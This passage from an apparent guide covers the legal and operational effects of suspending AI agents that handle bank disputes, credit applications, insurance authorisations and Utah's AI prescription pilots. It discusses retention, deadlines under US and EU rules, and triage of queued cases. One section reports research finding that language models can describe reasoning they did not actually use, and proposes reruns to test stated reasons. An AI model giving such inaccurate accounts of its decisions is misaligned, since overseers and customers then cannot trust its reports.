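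A snapshot of the whole agent at 10:00 might contain details of 3,800 customers, from the 1,200 disputes and 2,600 credit applications. If one customer sues, the bank may need that customer's records for years, but it has no such reason to keep everyone else's. The bank should extract the records each case requires, store them for the appropriate retention period, and delete the full snapshot once the suspension and any investigation are over.

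Deleting one customer's data from a tamper-evident log is awkward, because the deletion looks like tampering. A bank can instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data are due for deletion. The log stays intact, but that customer's data can no longer be read. The bank should check that its data protection authority accepts this as deletion. It also needs a list of deletions made since each checkpoint, because restoring an old checkpoint can bring back data that the bank told a customer it had erased.

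### The agent's account of its own reasoning

A language model can describe reasoning it did not use, as research cited in the Financial Stability Board's draft found, so an agent's explanation may not be an accurate record of why it made a decision. Anything the agent wrote at the time is still worth keeping, since it may show which document the agent misread. An explanation that staff request afterwards is less reliable, because the model composes new text, possibly without the material it had when it decided.

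The inputs, tool calls and replies are better evidence, as long as software outside the agent recorded them. They show what information the agent had and what it did, but not which facts determined its actions.

If the bank has saved enough information, it can test whether the agent's stated reason for a decision was the main one. Suppose the agent refused an applicant and gave a short employment history as the reason. Staff could run the saved application 20 times on an isolated copy of the agent, then another 20 times with five more years of employment. If the copy refuses 18 times in the first set and 17 in the second, employment history was probably not the main reason. If refusals fall from 18 to 3, it probably was. Staff need to repeat the runs because a single result could differ by chance. They also need the original model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time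 a customer complains.

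## Legal deadlines in banking, payments and trading

Most legal deadlines run from an event outside the AI system, such as a customer's phone call, letter or application, so suspending the agent at 10:00 on the Tuesday does not reset them.

### How a legal clock works

To work out a deadline, staff need to know which event started the period, which days count, what the bank must do before the period ends, whether anything extends it and what happens if the bank is late. The answers can differ between two complaints that look the same.

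When a customer reports a debit card payment they did not make, the complaint falls under Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a phone call is enough to start the time limit, and the bank must investigate without waiting for written confirmation. The same complaint about a credit card falls under Regulation Z, and the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* requires the customer's notice to be in writing. The two rules also cover different complaints. A parcel that never arrived is a billing error under Regulation Z but is not on Regulation E's list of errors. Staff who inherit 1,200 "disputes" therefore have to know how each customer paid before they can tell what is due and when.

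Both deadlines run from when the bank receives the notice, whether or not the agent has read it. If a complaint reaches the right inbox at 9:50 on Tuesday, the bank must count from Tuesday, even if nobody opens it until Thursday.

A few deadlines depend partly on the bank's own actions and are easy to misjudge. Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from a *completed* application, which means the lender has received everything it regularly considers, including the credit report. If the bank halts the agent before it has ordered the report, the application stays incomplete and the 30 days do not begin. But the bank cannot put off ordering the report to gain time, because the regulation also requires reasonable diligence in collecting the information. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, gives prompt requests for credit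 reports as an example of this diligence. A bank that leaves reports unordered for two weeks because its agent is off has probably breached that duty.

The deadline for suspicious-activity reports is harder to apply when an AI agent both raises the alert and reviews it. A US bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that point to money laundering or certain other crimes. US examiners count from when a review gives the bank reason to suspect a crime, not from the automated alert, though the review must be prompt. If the agent raised and reviewed an alert on Monday and concluded that a customer was laundering money, the 30 days could start on Monday or when an employee reads that conclusion. Counting from Monday is safer, but it requires searching the agent's notes for such conclusions soon after the halt.

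Regulation E's first deadline is in business days. The *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (1978), which the regulation implements, defines a business day as one on which the bank's offices are open to the public for substantially all of its business, so a day counts if the branches opened as usual. Regulation B's 30-day deadline includes weekends. Regulation Z's deadline is two complete billing cycles, so if a customer's cycle ends on the last day of each month and the notice arrives on 15 January, the bank has until 31 March.

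The rules also differ in what the bank must do by the deadline. Under Regulation B, it must mail or deliver the notice, or tell the applicant if the rule allows an oral notice. If the agent refuses an application on day 20 but the notice is still in the queue on day 31, the bank has missed the deadline. Regulation E gives the bank ten business days to reach a decision and three more to report it. For an ordinary EU payment, the money must reach the recipient's bank by the deadline.

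### The main deadlines

The table lists the deadlines most likely to be running when a bank suspends an agent. The US consumer deadlines come from Regulation E, Regulation Z, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* and the credit-reporting law in the U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The European deadlines come from the EU's Payment Services Directive, Instant Payments Regulation and securities laws, and from the complaint rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

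| Clock | Starts with | Time allowed | Extension or alternative | If the firm is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit decision (Regulation B) | Completed application | 30 days to notify the applicant | A counteroffer within the 30 days | Actual damages, and punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case |
| US electronic-transfer error (Regulation E) | Customer's notice, oral or written | 10 business days to decide | 45 days with provisional credit, or 90 for some transfers | Damages, tripled in some cases |
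| US card billing error (Regulation Z) | Customer's written notice | 30 days to acknowledge; two complete billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve | None | The bank generally has to credit the disputed amount |
| US credit-report dispute | Notice of the dispute | 30 days | 15 more days if the customer sends relevant information | The credit bureau deletes what it cannot verify |
| US suspicious-activity report | First detection of the facts | 30 calendar days | 60 days if the bank has identified no suspect | Regulatory penalties |
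| EU ordinary payment | Receipt of the order | End of the next business day | One more business day for paper orders | Charges and interest caused by the delay |
| EU instant payment in euros | Receipt of the order | 10 seconds, at any hour | None | Without confirmation, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account at once |
| UK complaint | Receipt of the complaint | 8 weeks, or 15 business days for most payment complaints | 35 business days for payment complaints in exceptional cases | The customer can go to the ombudsman |
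| Securities settlement | The trade | One business day in the US, two in the EU and UK | None for most exchange trades | A failed settlement, with cash penalties in the EU |
| EU transaction report | The trade | End of the next working day | None | Regulatory penalties |

The EU and UK plan to shorten settlement to one business day on 11 October 2027. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (Orrick InfoBytes, 2026) lists three principal changes, which concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the notice deadlines.

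The Regulation B row applies to consumers and to most businesses with revenue of $1 million or less, with some differences in the form of the notice for businesses. A CFPB document on pandemic loans explains that larger businesses are entitled to an answer within a reasonable time. Notice within 30 days always counts as reasonable.

In credit-report disputes, the bank is usually the firm that supplied the information. The credit bureau may take up to five business days to pass a dispute on, which leaves the bank roughly three weeks of the bureau's 30 days. If the agent normally answers these queries and nobody takes over, the bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify. A genuine default could then be missing from the file that the next lender sees. Customers can also complain directly to the bank, which a CFPB rule requires to investigate and reply within the same period. The bureau has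 45 days if the customer found the error in a free annual report, according to the CFPB's page *What does the credit reporting company do after I notify it of an error*.

Under Regulation Z, a bank that misses the deadline for explaining why a charge was correct generally has to credit the customer, even if the merchant later produces a signed delivery receipt. A suspension that delays the explanation by a week could therefore cost the bank the full value of a dispute it would have won.

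No employee can take over an instant payment within ten seconds, so the fallback has to be other software. A bank whose agent screens instant payments for fraud needs a set of fixed rules that can start screening immediately.

If a US trading agent buys shares on Monday and is suspended on Tuesday, the payment to settle the trade is due that same day, so whoever takes over the cash arrangements has only hours to complete them.

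### Regulation B's "inadvertent error"

Several laws excuse some late responses. They mention breakdowns and mistakes but not deliberate halts, so it is often unclear whether suspending an AI system is a valid excuse.

Regulation B is the most generous. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, a late credit notice is not a violation if it results from an "inadvertent error", but the lender must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. The official commentary lists computer malfunction and printing errors as examples, but the definition is narrower than they suggest. The lender must show that the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical, was unintentional, and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors.

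If the agent crashes at 4 p.m. and 40 letters due that day do not go out, the bank has a good case for being excused for missing the deadline. The outcome is less clear if the bank switches the agent off itself.

One reading is that the bank cannot qualify because none of its actions was an error. It chose to halt the agent, knew that the letters would stop, and decided how many people to put on the work. The other reading is that the test under the regulation is whether the missed notice was unintentional, and that the malfunction caused it. On this reading, the bank is like a clerk who misses the last post because of a faulty printer, even though the clerk chose to switch the printer off when it smudged the letters.

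The second reading seems plausible for the first day or so, when staff are still finding out what is in the queue, but it gets weaker as the suspension continues. If staff knew on Tuesday that a notice was due on Friday and the bank had people who could write it, a missed notice looks like a staffing choice. A suspension for a planned upgrade would fail on either reading, since nothing had malfunctioned. A suspension at a bank with no fallback would also fail, because the bank could hardly show that it had procedures to prevent late notices.

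The commentary also excludes errors of legal judgment. If the bank's compliance department tells staff that a suspension stops the 30-day period from running, and they miss the deadline for notices as a result, the provision does not protect the bank because the mistake is a legal one.

Under Regulation B, declining a purchase at the checkout because the authorisation system is not working does not normally count as *adverse action*, the term for a refusal or similar decision that requires notice. A bank whose agent approves card purchases therefore does not have to notify every customer whose card was declined during an outage. The exception does not cover loan applications.

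### The malfunction defence for US transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for the harm it causes by failing to make a consumer's transfer correctly and on time. The bank has a defence if the failure resulted from a technical malfunction that the customer knew about when trying to make the transfer or, for a recurring payment, at the time the payment should have gone out.

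A deliberate halt raises two problems here, the first being whether there was a malfunction at all. If the agent was paying people twice, the bank can argue that this malfunction led to the halt, which led to the missed transfer. A court might instead take "malfunction" to mean that the system could not make the transfer, in which case an agent that the bank switched off would not count. The Act does not say how direct the connection between the malfunction and the missed transfer has to be.

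The second problem is whether the customer knew about the malfunction. A notice in the bank's app at 10:05 that transfers are unavailable may cover customers who try to send money afterwards. It probably does not cover a customer who on Monday scheduled a single transfer for Tuesday at midnight. The Act defines preauthorised transfers as those that recur at regular intervals, so for a single transfer the relevant moment is when the customer tried to initiate it. On Monday the malfunction had not yet happened. The bank should therefore send these scheduled transfers by other means before it handles new ones.

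The bank also has a defence if the failure was caused by circumstances beyond its control, provided that it took reasonable care to prevent them and acted with the diligence they required. A bank would struggle to use this defence if the failure resulted from its own decision, but might qualify if an attack forced that decision. If neither defence applies and the failure was an unintentional error despite suitable procedures, the bank still owes the customer's actual losses.

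These defences cover transfers that the bank failed to make, but not late answers to disputes. For late answers, the bank has to rely on the Act's general defence for a genuine, unintentional error that occurred despite reasonable procedures, which raises the same question about deliberate halts as Regulation B. The law behind Regulation Z has a similar defence, and National Mortgage Professional's *Unintentional TILA Violations* (2015) includes computer malfunctions and programming errors among its examples. A faulty agent is closer to a programming error, but the defence protects the lender from civil liability and probably would not let the bank keep a disputed amount after the deadline.

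The Act suspends a customer's obligation to pay when a system malfunction prevents a transfer to someone who has agreed to accept electronic payment. The suspension lasts until the transfer can go through, unless the recipient asks in writing for another form of payment. A tenant whose rent fails to arrive may be able to rely on this rule against the landlord, but it does not reduce the bank's own liability.

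All of this applies only to accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. The Act does not cover the supplier invoices among the bank's 140 payments, so contracts and commercial law determine what the bank owes if it pays them late.

### The EU rule on unforeseeable circumstances

Article 93 of the EU's Payment Services Directive relieves a bank of liability in "abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond its control, if it could not have avoided the consequences despite all efforts. A bank controls its decision to halt an agent. It may not control the fault that led to the decision, but software faults are foreseeable, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to plan for them. If the ordinary payment software was available and nobody switched to it, the bank could have avoided the resulting delay.

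The bank has a somewhat better argument if the failure is at the AI supplier, because the bank did not cause it. But the bank still has to explain why it could not send payments without the supplier's model.

Article 93 also applies where other EU or national law binds the bank, which helps if an authority orders the bank to freeze a payment. But an order to stop using an AI system does not forbid the payment, and an employee could still send it. The same applies to a duty to suspend a high-risk system under the AI Act, which might explain why the agent is off but not why nobody did its work.

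The bank also cannot avoid the deadline by refusing payment orders until the agent is running again. Article 79 of the same directive generally forbids it to refuse an authorised order that meets the conditions in the customer's contract, unless other law prohibits the payment.

Supervisors can be lenient even when the law has no exception. In *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 21 (Winter 2020)*, the CFPB described violations by mortgage servicers dealing with the effects of natural disasters. It recorded the violations but did not formally require corrective action, and the servicers made plans for extra staff. A bank that halts its own agent has a weaker case for leniency than a servicer dealing with a natural disaster. Supervisory leniency also does not prevent customers from suing.

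The bank should assume that a suspension does not excuse any missed deadline. It should still collect evidence for a defence as it goes along, including when the malfunction began, when staff took over and what delayed each late notice, because it would have to prove these things later.

### A credit application on day 27

Suppose the Tuesday is 9 March 2027. An applicant for a $15,000 car loan completed the application on Wednesday 10 February, so Tuesday is day 27 and the bank must give notice by Friday 12 March. Regulation B doesn't allow an extension. The file contains payslips, a credit report and a note from 9:55 in which the agent recommends refusal because of a short employment history.

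The simplest solution is for a loan officer to assess the application before Friday evening. If the officer approves it, paying out the loan is sufficient notice. If not, the bank has to send a written refusal, and mailing it on Friday is enough even if it arrives on Monday.

If the fallback scoring formula supports a loan of only $8,000, the bank could also make a counteroffer for that amount by Friday. It then has 90 days from the offer to send a refusal notice if the applicant does not accept, or it can put the offer and the refusal in one letter. But it should not invent a small offer just to gain time, since the applicant may need the car next week and a loan for half the price would not buy it.

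If something is missing that only the applicant can supply, such as a second payslip, the bank can instead send a written notice by day 30 of the original application. The notice must list what the bank needs, set a reasonable time to reply and warn that the bank will otherwise take the application no further. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an applicant who replies in time is entitled to a new assessment, and the bank has 30 days to give notice if it refuses. This is a legitimate way to get more time only if the information is really missing. The bank may also have to explain why the agent did not ask for the payslip in February, given the duty of reasonable diligence.

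If the bank still misses the Friday deadline, it should send a properly considered decision as soon as it can, on Monday if possible. The inadvertent-error provision requires prompt correction, so a bank that waits until the agent is running again will find it harder to rely on that provision.

### A transfer dispute on business day 9

On Wednesday 24 February, a customer phoned to say that a $600 transfer from a current account was unauthorised. With no bank holidays in between, Tuesday 9 March is business day 9. The bank has until the end of Wednesday 10 March to decide, unless it credits the customer provisionally.

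*Provisional credit* returns the disputed money to the customer's account while the bank investigates. Regulation E allows it when the bank is "unable to complete" the investigation within ten business days, whereas the Act simply lets the bank credit the customer instead of deciding by then. A bank that has lost the agent doing the investigation probably qualifies under both wordings.

| Date | What the bank has to do |
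|---|---|
| Wednesday 10 March | Decide, or credit the $600 with any interest |
| Friday 12 March, if it credits on Wednesday | Tell the customer the amount and date of the credit |
| Saturday 10 April | Finish the investigation |
| Within one business day of finding an error | Correct it |
| Within three business days of finishing | Report the result to the customer |

The investigation deadline would be Tuesday 25 May if the dispute involved a debit card purchase in a shop or by phone, a transfer that began abroad, or a transfer made within 30 days of the first deposit to a new account. For new accounts, the first deadline is also longer, at 20 business days instead of ten.

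Before suspending the agent, the bank needs a procedure that lets staff post the credit without it. Staff also need to get the amount right. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks giving provisional credit late, not at all, or without the interest due. If the bank has reason to believe a transfer was unauthorised and has met certain conditions, it may withhold up to $50.

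Giving provisional credit costs a bank little compared with missing the deadline. Suppose 90 disputes averaging $400 fall due by Wednesday. The bank credits $36,000, much of which it would have had to refund anyway. If it later finds no error in a quarter of the cases, it can take back $9,000. It must explain its findings in writing and notify the customer of the debit. For five business days after that notice, it must also honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging for the overdraft. If it can't recover a third of the $9,000, it loses $3,000. A customer who sues successfully over a missed deadline can get between $100 and $1,000 on top of any actual loss, plus legal costs. Most customers would never sue, but 30 successful claims would cost the bank at least $3,000.

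For a very small dispute, the bank can skip the investigation and permanently refund the customer. It must still follow the rest of the procedure, such as reporting the result.

The other rules offer no equivalent. Regulation Z allows a temporary correction to a card account, but this does not extend the deadline. Regulation B has nothing like provisional credit, since a lender cannot practically approve a loan temporarily while it is still deciding on the application.

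### Refusing in a hurry

A manager with hundreds of credit notices due and too few staff might be tempted to refuse every application on its last day and invite people to apply again. The bank would meet the 30-day deadline but would probably break the rule on giving reasons for refusals.

A US lender must give the applicant the principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". If nobody has assessed the application, a reason such as "insufficient income" would be false, because nothing in the applicant's file led to the refusal. The lender also cannot call the application incomplete if the file contains enough to decide on. Under the instructions for the regulation's sample forms, in a copy on CustomsMobile, it cannot tick the nearest reason when the real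 one is missing. The accurate reason would be that the lender had switched off its agent and run out of time, and giving that reason would do little to help it in court.

Sending out the agent's own refusals is quicker but carries a similar risk. In the car loan case, the agent gave a short employment history as its reason, but that may not be what determined its decision. When a person makes the decision, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to what that person reviewed. If a loan officer reviews the file and refuses because of missed payments, the letter must give missed payments as the reason. If the bank uses a scoring formula first and an officer second, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed, or from both if both contributed. Staff therefore have to check the agent's draft letters before reusing them.

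Rejecting disputes in a hurry is riskier still. Under Regulation Z, the bank must investigate reasonably before it rejects a billing error claim, and it may not reject one automatically because the customer did not supply a police report. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer can recover triple damages if the bank knowingly and wilfully found no error when the evidence could not reasonably support that finding. Triple damages also apply if the bank did not provisionally credit the account in time and either did not investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for believing that the account was correct.

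If the bank cannot meet a credit deadline properly, a late notice with accurate reasons is better than a punctual one with false reasons. The late notice might qualify as an inadvertent error, but a decision to send unchecked reasons is intentional. Applicants generally have five years to sue, and their lawyers could easily find the pattern in several hundred letters with the same date and the same reason.

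## Legal deadlines in healthcare, insurance and public benefits

A bank can usually make up for a late payment with money, but if a health insurer approves an operation a week late, the patient's condition may already have worsened. Under some health and insurance laws, a request also counts as refused or approved if no one answers it by a set time. An insurer that halts its agent has to know what will happen to each open request if it goes unanswered, and when.

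### Approval before treatment

*Prior authorisation* is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Since 1 January 2026, a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs or oversees the main public health insurance programmes, has set time limits for many of these decisions. The programmes covered include Medicaid, for people with low incomes, and Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public coverage meant mainly for older people (NCPA, *CMS finalizes prior authorization rule for medical claims*, 2024). Insurers on the federal marketplaces are subject to the rule but not to its time limits. The rule does not cover decisions about drugs.

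The insurer has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven calendar days to decide a standard one. The seven-day limit is new for many plans. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* notes that Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care plans previously had 14 days. According to *MA appeal chart*, a summary of the rules, a Medicare Advantage plan must treat a request as urgent if the doctor says that waiting the standard period could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

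Both periods are upper limits. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains that the insurer must respond as fast as the patient's condition requires. If a patient needs an answer within 20 hours, an insurer that takes 30 hours has broken the rule, even though its dashboard shows 42 hours left before the deadline. Staff who sort the halted agent's queue by legal deadline alone will miss such cases.

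The rule also limits what the insurer can send back electronically. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* allows three responses: an approval that states when it ends, a refusal with a specific reason, or a request for information needed to decide. A message that the system is unavailable is not an allowed response.

### Employers, insurers and benefit offices

Other rules cover most private employers' health plans, ordinary insurance claims and applications for public benefits. The table lists the main deadlines, with California as the example of state insurance law.

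| Clock | Time allowed | If the answer is late |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation under the CMS rule | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 7 days | In Medicare Advantage, it counts as a refusal that the patient can appeal |
| Employer health plan | 72 hours if urgent, 15 days for other requests before treatment, 30 days for bills after it | The patient can generally sue without finishing the plan's own appeals |
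| Drug request to a California health insurer | 24 hours if urgent, otherwise 72 hours | It counts as approval |
| Property or car insurance claim in California | 15 days to acknowledge, 40 days from proof of the claim to accept or deny | The regulator can fine the insurer |
| Medicaid application | 45 days, or 90 if it depends on a disability | The applicant can ask for a hearing |
| Food assistance (SNAP) application | 7 days for households with almost no money, otherwise 30 days | The state must backdate the benefits if it caused the delay |

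An employer health plan can take 15 more days to decide a non-urgent claim, but only for reasons beyond its control, and deliberately suspending an AI system may not qualify. The plan must also notify the patient of the extension before the original period ends, so even when an extension is justified, it needs someone to send these notices while the system is suspended.

An insurer that needs longer than California's 40 days must explain why in writing within that period, and again every 30 days after that. If the agent normally sends these letters, the insurer has to meet this second set of deadlines without it during a halt, and they may not appear in any list of open claims.

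Suspending a benefits agent can have opposite effects on two programmes in the same office. Medicaid continues to cover existing members until the state finds them ineligible, so a halt during renewals leaves them insured. Food assistance stops at the end of the household's approved period unless the state renews it. If one agent handles both programmes and the state halts it on the 25th of the month, some families will keep their Medicaid coverage but lose food assistance within a week.

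### When silence counts as a decision

Under the Medicare Advantage rules, a plan's failure to give timely notice "constitutes an adverse organization determination and may be appealed", according to the text published by FindLaw. The same applies to urgent requests. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal protects patients from waiting indefinitely, because it gives them a decision to appeal.

This protection is limited. Nobody made the refusal, so it comes without reasons to argue against, and the patient may not know that the deadline has passed. The appeal also goes first to the same plan, which has another 72 hours if the case is urgent. A short-staffed plan could therefore take six days before anyone outside it sees the file. Under a rule on FindLaw for plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid, a plan that also misses the appeal deadline must forward a dispute over Medicare benefits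 to an independent reviewer.

A patient may be able to appeal before the deadline passes. The *Code of Federal Regulations* lists a plan's failure to approve care in time as an appealable decision if the delay would harm the patient's health.

In California, state law treats a complete prescription drug request as approved if the insurer does not respond within 24 or 72 hours. If an insurer halts its agent on a Friday evening and has no weekend staff, every complete request that was open at that point will be approved by Monday night. For most patients, a wrongful approval is better than a wrongful refusal, since a doctor has already prescribed the drug. But the insurer loses a check that might have caught a dangerous combination of drugs. Staff also have to remove any refusals the agent had drafted, because a patient who receives one after the deadline may give up a drug the insurer has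 to cover.

The California rule does not cover Medicare Advantage plans, which have their own federal rules. State insurance law also generally does not bind employers who pay their workers' claims themselves. An insurer that serves all these groups needs a field in each case file that records the legal effect of not responding by the deadline.

A missed deadline can also simply be a breach. If a California insurer takes more than 40 days to decide a car claim, the claim is neither approved nor refused, and the insurer must still decide it. The regulator can fine the insurer up to $5,000 for each violation, or up to $10,000 if the violation was wilful. Under the state's regulations, a violation is wilful if the insurer was willing to do the act or leave it undone, even if it did not intend to break the law. An insurer that halted its agent, knew which claims were due and assigned nobody to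 them might well meet that definition.

A late answer from a Medicare Advantage plan could count as a refusal for the patient and, if it is part of a substantial failure to provide necessary care, also lead to a fine for the plan. HHS, the US health department, notes that CMS can fine a plan for such a failure when it harms the patient or is likely to.

Under Medicaid rules, a state may not deny an application because the state ran out of time to decide. The rules excuse delays caused by an emergency beyond the agency's control, but the state must document the reason for the delay in the applicant's file. An attack that forces a state to halt its AI agent might qualify as such an emergency, but a planned upgrade would not.

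### An urgent request with 12 hours left

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan receives an urgent request at 10 p.m. on Saturday 6 March 2027. A hospital wants to move a stroke patient to a rehabilitation hospital, and the doctor has said that a week's wait would endanger the patient's recovery. The plan suspends its agent 60 hours later, at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The plan has until 10 p.m. that day to decide and tell the patient.

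On Sunday the agent asked the hospital for a therapist's assessment, which arrived on Monday evening. At 9:50 on Tuesday it drafted a refusal, on the grounds that a nursing home would be enough. The clinician who takes over needs:

- the time the plan received the request, and the deadline
- the doctor's statement about urgency and a direct phone number
- the medical records, including Monday's assessment, which may be in the agent's inbox and nowhere else
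- the coverage criteria for inpatient rehabilitation
- a list of what the agent asked for and what it told the hospital or the patient
- the draft refusal, clearly marked as unsent

It would be wise to read the draft last, so that it does not colour the reading of the records.

The clinician must first decide whether the patient can safely wait until 10 p.m., which may take a call to the hospital, and then whether the records are sufficient, before deciding whether to approve the request. If a refusal on medical grounds seems likely, Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise to review it first, so an administrator cannot simply send the agent's draft.

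If the file reaches the clinician by 11 a.m., the clinician has four hours to read it and speak to the hospital before 3 p.m. A decision by 5 p.m. would leave five hours before the deadline. The plan may refuse by phone if it mails written confirmation within three days. A call at 9:30 p.m. would therefore be in time, but that is too late in the evening to phone a stroke patient comfortably.

The plan might consider extending the deadline, which the rules allow in "extraordinary, exigent, or other non-routine circumstances". The sudden loss of an agent might count, but the extension must also be in the patient's interest. Waiting for a missing brain scan could meet that requirement, but waiting because the plan has too few clinicians on duty would not, since it helps only the plan.

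If the evidence is still unclear at 9 p.m., a wrong refusal could do much more harm than a wrong approval. Approving unnecessary rehabilitation might cost the plan $20,000, but a wrong refusal, or a failure to answer that becomes one, might leave the patient with a permanently weaker arm. Since an approval has to state when it ends, the clinician could approve the first seven days and review the case before they run out. This resembles a bank's provisional credit, except that the plan generally can't take the money back. The plan also can't use the short period to cut off care that the patient still needs, because Medicare Advantage approvals must last as long as medically necessary.

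The plan could have made this case much easier by requiring the agent to decide every urgent request within 24 hours or pass it to a clinician. A person would then have had the file since Sunday night.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against selected companies so that they can test AI systems that renew or write prescriptions. The first company was Doctronic, whose system began renewing existing prescriptions in January 2026. A physician initially approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and in later phases the AI can send renewals itself. About three months in, the pilot was still in the first phase and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

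In April, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state declined, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reported. Doctronic's contract has no provision for requests already in its system when a suspension takes effect.

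The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets either one end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic's legal protection stops when the termination notice arrives. The company must send the state a report within 30 days of the pilot's end, but the agreement does not require it to finish pending requests, hand them to anyone or tell the patients.

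The effect would depend on how far each request had got. If the AI had recommended a renewal but not sent it, a licensed physician could review and send it under ordinary law. If a pharmacy had received a renewal but not yet dispensed the drug, there is a good argument that the prescription was still valid, because the AI sent it while the protection applied and it carried a physician's name. But the terms do not settle this, and a cautious pharmacist might refuse.

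Utah's newer pilots specify a fallback for when the AI is paused, which the Doctronic agreement does not. In these pilots, Nolla Health's system prescribes acne treatments and Expect Fitness's plans pelvic floor therapy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the companies must report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report triggers an immediate pause of the autonomous work and a return to full physician review. The document gives no deadline for a physician to review requests already waiting. Slides from the State of Utah list improved continuity-of-care requirements among the changes to the Doctronic pilot, without giving details.

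There may not be enough physicians to take over if the AI is halted. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. While physicians approve every renewal, halting the AI adds little to the number of cases they must see. Once the AI sends its own renewals, a halt would raise the number of requests that need a physician before renewal from 28 in every 100 to all 100. To prepare for a halt, the company would have to keep the extra physicians available through months when it hardly needed them.

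How much a delay matters depends on the drug. Nolla's pilot covers only eight creams, gels and similar treatments, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Most patients could wait a week for one. Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and running out of either raises a patient's risk of stroke. Utah has since changed the agreement so that each group of drugs moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions and with the state's approval. The blood thinners could therefore still be under full physician review after the AI has started renewing allergy tablets by itself.

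A third company, Legion Health, has permission to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. A suspended system can't detect these signs, so if the patient can still type into the app, a message about suicide could sit unread. Legion would have to close the chat or have a person monitor it as soon as the system is suspended.

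An agreement could deal with most of this in one paragraph that requires the company to list every open request and how many days of medicine the patient has left, give the list to a physician the same day, and tell the patients and their pharmacies who is now responsible.

### What money can and cannot repair

If a bank pays a supplier three days late, it can add interest, which leaves the supplier roughly as well off as if it had been paid on time. A car insurer that settles late can do the same for a customer if it also covers the cost of a hired car. Even in finance, though, interest doesn't make up for some delays, such as one that makes a buyer lose a house.

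Public benefits are harder to classify because the money can arrive in full but too late. A family that waits an extra month for $600 of food assistance may eventually get all of it, but the children have gone short of food in the meantime. Medicaid can cover bills from up to three months before the application under the rules in force in 2026, and from a shorter period for applications made from January 2027. This helps someone who went to hospital without insurance, but not someone who stayed at home with chest pain because they had none.

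An insurer can accept a gap of several days in processing bills for past treatment and budget for the interest, because money can make up for a late reimbursement. Before the agent stops, a clinician needs to be ready to take over urgent requests, because a delay could cause a patient to miss an operation or interrupt a course of medicine, and compensation can't restore the patient's health.

Approving everything during a suspension would avoid the delays, but someone has to pay for the mistaken approvals. In food assistance, it is often the household, because states recover overpayments even when the agency caused them, usually by reducing later benefits. A family that gets $200 too much in March may have less to spend on food for the rest of the year.

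## Choosing which queued cases to handle first

A bank that suspends its agent with 3,800 open cases must first separate the cases that still need a decision from those where the agent made a decision but had not issued it. A case counts as decided only if the log shows that the agent reached an outcome and completed every check the bank requires beforehand. A case with only a note recommending refusal is still undecided.

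### Release, recheck or discard

*Releasing* a decision means issuing it as it stands. *Rechecking* it means having a person compare it with the evidence and then adopt or change it. *Discarding* it means deciding the case again from the original documents and keeping the agent's version only as a record. The choice depends on why the bank suspended the agent and on whether the fault could have affected that decision.

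| Reason for the suspension | The fault could not have affected the decision | It could have, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected error | Release after checking a sample | Recheck, or discard if the agent's evidence is also unreliable |
| Security incident | Recheck against records the intruder could not change | Discard |
| Supplier failure | Release if the agent finished before the outage | Recheck |
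| Legal order | Release only if the order allows it | Recheck or discard, depending on the order |
| Planned change | Release | Treat as a suspected error |

Suppose the credit agent began misreading payslips at 9:30. The fault didn't affect its earlier decisions, or later ones for applicants who sent tax returns instead. But the agent has often made errors before the first one staff notice, so a safer cut-off is the last time someone confirmed that it was reading payslips correctly.

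The direction of the error also matters. If the agent was overestimating incomes, its approvals are suspect but its refusals probably are not, because an applicant refused on an inflated income would normally be refused on the true one. Staff would still have to check the reasons given in the refusal letters.

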